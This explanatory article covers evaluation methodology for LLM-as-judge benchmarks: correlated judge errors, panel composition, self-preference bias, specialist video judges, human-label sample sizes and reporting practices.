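If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are together worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. Nine judges are worth nine votes if r is 0 and one vote if r is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

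The panel was right on 72.0% of the items. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the panel was right on about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% here and beat the panel on two similar tests, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But identifying the best judge requires human labels, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for a team that has none.

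When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of this quality would almost never all make the same mistake, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it looks.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

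These figures probably overstate how often the judges were plainly wrong. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, and a judge counts as mistaken if it agrees with 40 people and disagrees with 60. By the same formula, ten human answers drawn at random for each item were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though that is still about twice as many as the nine models provided.

Other work on text suggests that the problem isn't limited to Kohli's nine models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The study also shows that pooling their votes can make a result look more precise than it is. If ten judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes. Near a 50% result, treating those votes as separate observations gives a margin of error of about 3 points, but 100 pairs only justify a margin of about 10.

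Adding many more judges didn't help either. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models supplied only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same kinds of task. Changing the members of smaller panels helped slightly. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with judges that made different mistakes. This raised panel accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the new members ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy. Finding the right replacements takes human labels, however.

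### Why leaving out the competitor's own model isn't enough

Benchmarks often prevent a model from judging its own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. The researchers measured resemblance by how often two models gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine judges, who were not shown the correct answers, marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions.

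Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

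Even a judge that doesn't favour related models will accept a wrong answer if it has learned the same falsehood as the model it is grading. As with self-preference, a reference answer should help.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A panel of the newest and strongest judges may therefore make fewer errors than an older panel, but a larger proportion of those errors may be shared among the judges.

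### What happens when a weak judge joins?

A panel can be worse than its best member even if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If each has one vote, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weak judges can outvote the strong one.

In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found a related problem with judges that watch video. Five models answered questions about real videos, and the judges scored the answers from 1 to 5. In the panel version, GPT-4o read reviews from several weaker judges before giving the final score.

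GPT-4o did better alone than after reading the other reviews. Alone, it had a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.60 on questions about social context. With the reviews, its average kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.43 across the 11 categories of question. One of the reviewers, Video-LLaVA, gave nearly every model a score close to 4 and agreed with the study's standard no better than chance. When the researchers kept only the most reliable reviewers for each category, the results were still worse than GPT-4o's alone.

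The standard in this study was a debate between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Both models had the reference answers but not the videos, and no person graded the answers. GPT-4o was therefore both a judge and part of the standard, which may have inflated its solo result. The study didn't test voting, but it shows that bad reviews can mislead a capable judge, which is a good reason to collect each judge's verdict separately and combine them afterwards.

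### What averaging removes

Averaging works best against preferences that only one judge has. Koyama and colleagues found that models judging image captions favoured their own. They combined GPT-4o with four open models and fitted each model's weight to about 26,000 human ratings. GPT-4o's preference for its own captions was 1.08 standard deviations when it judged alone without reference captions, while the combined judge's preference for them was 0.23. The combined judge also showed less preference for Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions than Gemini did, although Gemini wasn't one of its members.

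Its agreement with people hardly changed. On one set of captions, the correlation (Kendall's τ, which compares rankings) rose from 0.561 with GPT-4o alone to 0.564. On another, it fell from 0.615 to 0.590.

Part of the drop in bias occurs because the scale measures how far a judge departs from the other judges, and a combination of several judges will naturally fall near the middle. Like the residual method, the scale can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

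*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) gives a medical example of judges sharing an error. The researchers averaged the scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave to diagnoses written by other models. The three judges agreed closely, but their average was consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers used 300 expert scores to correct this bias, which adding another equally strict model would not have done.

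For video, the main benefit of averaging the three panels in *VibeVideoBench* was that it broke most of the ties.

A panel of closed judges also has several retirement dates. If each of three judges lasts two years and their dates are evenly spread, the panel changes every eight months. If the benchmark's maintainers include at least one open judge and publish each judge's scores separately, they can continue the open judge's series of scores after the closed judges are retired.

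### How close are general-purpose open judges?

The answer depends heavily on the test. The table shows kappas from Norman and colleagues' comparison of 21 judges on human preferences (MT-Bench) and objective correctness (JudgeBench).

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 0.486 | 0.545 |
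| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 0.461 | 0.720 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-oss 120B (open) | 0.441 | 0.687 |

On MT-Bench, three of the four open judges beat GPT-4o, and the best was only 0.025 behind the leader. On JudgeBench, the best closed judge was well ahead of all four. Llama ranked fifth among the 21 judges on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, so its MT-Bench result would have been a poor reason to choose it for checking facts.

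JUDGE-BENCH (Bavaresco and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 judges on 20 language tasks and also found only a small gap between GPT-4o and large open models. It recommends checking a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it, and the results in the table support this recommendation.

The gap seems to vary in the same way on video. Across both qualities scored in *RoboJudge*, physics and instruction following, the open Qwen3.5-27B had a correlation of 0.573 with human ratings, compared with 0.630 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The difference was much larger on physics alone.

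A benchmark can test how much its choice of judge matters by scoring the same outputs with a second judge. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 systems that generate multi-shot videos, replacing Qwen3.8-27B with a ByteDance model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-lite. The overall ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.996 between the two versions, but the replacement affected only four of the benchmark's 11 measures. On those four, the correlations between the two judges' rankings ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, so some of the separate rankings did depend on the judge.

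### Specialist judges

Training a smaller model for one kind of video can close the gap. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 12,351 videos of robots and human hands to make RoboJudge-9B. They first trained it on written explanations and scores, then rewarded it each time its score exactly matched the human-checked one.

| Judge | Correlation with people on RoboJudge-Bench |
|---|---|
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.719 |
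| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best closed judge | 0.630 |
| PhyJudge-9B | 0.489 |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 0.401 |
| VideoScore2 | 0.202 |
| VideoPhy2 | 0.103 |
| VideoCon | 0.077 |

RoboJudge-9B matched the human score exactly 47% of the time. By the end of their training, pairs of human annotators gave the same score on 53% of practice videos. The two figures come from different videos, but they suggest that the model may have little room left to improve on exact matches.

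However, RoboJudge-9B had an advantage because the same group of annotators scored its training videos and the test videos by the same rules, although the source clips were different. The judge may have learned this group's scoring habits as well as how to recognise a bad grasp.

It isn't fully independent of closed judges either, because Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Seed 2.1 Lite drafted the training scores, which people then corrected. An annotator who sees a draft score of 4 may keep it, even if they would have given a 3 without the draft. People labelled the test videos without draft scores, so the comparison with Gemini is still fair.

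The last three judges in the table were also specialists, but they were trained on general video instead of robot video, and they did much worse here than the untrained Qwen model. RoboJudge-9B also did poorly outside robot video. On Physion-Eval, a test of physical realism in generated video, it could barely tell good videos from bad ones. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.093, up from 0.056 before training, and guessing would give 0.

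Huang, Qu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about text in 2024, describing trained judges as "task-specific classifiers". A specialist judge therefore suits a benchmark that keeps testing the same kind of video. If the benchmark adds cooking videos to a set of robot videos, its maintainers should not rely on the judge's old accuracy until people have checked it on the new videos.

If a judge's weights are public, researchers can keep using it after its provider retires it, but developers can also run it as often as they like and so tune their systems to its mistakes.

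### How many videos should people check?

For a simple random sample, the number of human labels needed is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected agreement and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. Suppose a team expects its judge to agree with people on 80% of videos and wants to know the true figure to within 5 percentage points. It needs 3.84 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05², or 246 videos. A margin of 10 points takes only 62, and a margin of 2.5 takes almost 1,000.

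Measuring the false positive rate takes more work because only videos that really fail count toward it. If the team expects a rate of 10% and again wants a margin of 5 points, it needs 139 failed videos. If one video in five fails, the team would need to label about 700 randomly chosen videos to find that many.

Rubric checks can make a sample look larger than it is. If people answer 50 checks on each of ten videos, they produce 500 labels, but someone who misunderstands a video may get many of its checks wrong. If errors on the same video have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for effective votes gives each set of 50 checks the weight of about 8.5 independent ones, so the 500 labels are equivalent to about 85. Annotators' time is usually better spent checking a few questions on many videos.

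The same reasoning favours labelling new videos over labelling the same ones repeatedly. Li, Yu and Li cite a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that supports this for large budgets, under certain assumptions about comparisons between two options. But a team still needs several people to label some of the videos, or it won't know how often they agree.

A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut that number by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it is judging. If a reliable estimate would take 400 human labels without a judge, it would still take at least 200 with such a judge.

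### Choosing the sample

People need to check some of the judges' unanimous verdicts as well as the videos on which the judges disagree. In Kohli's test, checking only the disagreements would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but people would have had to review 68% of the items. It would also have missed every case where all nine judges were wrong together, and given no estimate of how many there were.

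A team can check a larger share of the rarer verdict if it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. For example, if a judge passes 800 of 1,000 videos, people could check 100 passes and 100 failures.

| Judge's verdict | Videos | Checked | People say success | People say failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 800 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Fail | 200 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The judge passed 10 of the 80 real failures in the sample, but this 12.5% false positive rate understates the rate in the full set. Each checked video that the judge passed represents eight videos, while each one it failed represents two. The full set therefore contains about 80 failures that the judge passed and 140 that it caught, which gives a false positive rate of about 36%.

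The annotators shouldn't know which system made a video or what the judge decided. If the team uses human labels to improve the judge's prompt, it also needs human labels on new videos to measure the final version. Otherwise, the team will be testing the prompt on the same videos it was chosen to suit.

### A separate sample for each system and category

An average can hide a serious weakness. If four categories of video are equally common, and a judge agrees with people on 95% of videos in three of them and 50% in the fourth, its overall agreement is 84%. In *VideoGen-Agent*, overall agreement was high, but agreement on procedures was much weaker. Each system also needs its own sample, because the judge's error rates can differ between systems.

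Nine systems and four categories make 36 groups. Even with a margin of 10 points, which takes 62 videos per group, people would have to label about 2,200 videos. A team that can't label that many could combine categories where earlier checks found similar error rates, or report results only for the groups it has checked.

*MSBench* has one of the more thorough human checks among video benchmarks. Five annotators rated 780 videos and three compared 540 pairs, covering all 14 systems and 40% of the videos. Huang and colleagues report agreement separately for each measure. For single videos, the benchmark's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.90 for transitions between shots but only 0.31 for physical plausibility, a difference that a single overall figure would not show. The final ranking of systems correlated at 0.87 with people's preferences.

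Even this check was too small to measure the judge's errors on each system. People rated 218 videos for each of the four groups of measures, or about 16 per system. With 16 videos and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

### What to report about the judge

Readers need enough information to repeat the scoring, or at least to see why they can't. A benchmark should publish:

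- the judge's exact name and dated version, and the dates when it ran
- the full prompt and rubric, with any reference material and the program that reads the replies
- the number of frames, their size and whether the judge received sound
- the temperature and reasoning settings, the order of candidates, the number of runs and the rule for combining them
- the number of refusals, unreadable replies and missing videos for each system, and how each affected the score
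- every raw verdict, linked to a saved copy of the video
- the judge's error rates for each system and category, with the number of human labels, the margins of error and how often people agreed with each other

The raw verdicts are especially useful because they let a reader count ties or refusals differently, try a stricter pass mark, or check whether one category decided the ranking. If the benchmark used a panel, a reader can also see which judges made the same mistakes. This requires each judge's separate verdicts, because a panel of three nearly independent judges can have the same average accuracy as a panel of three near-copies.
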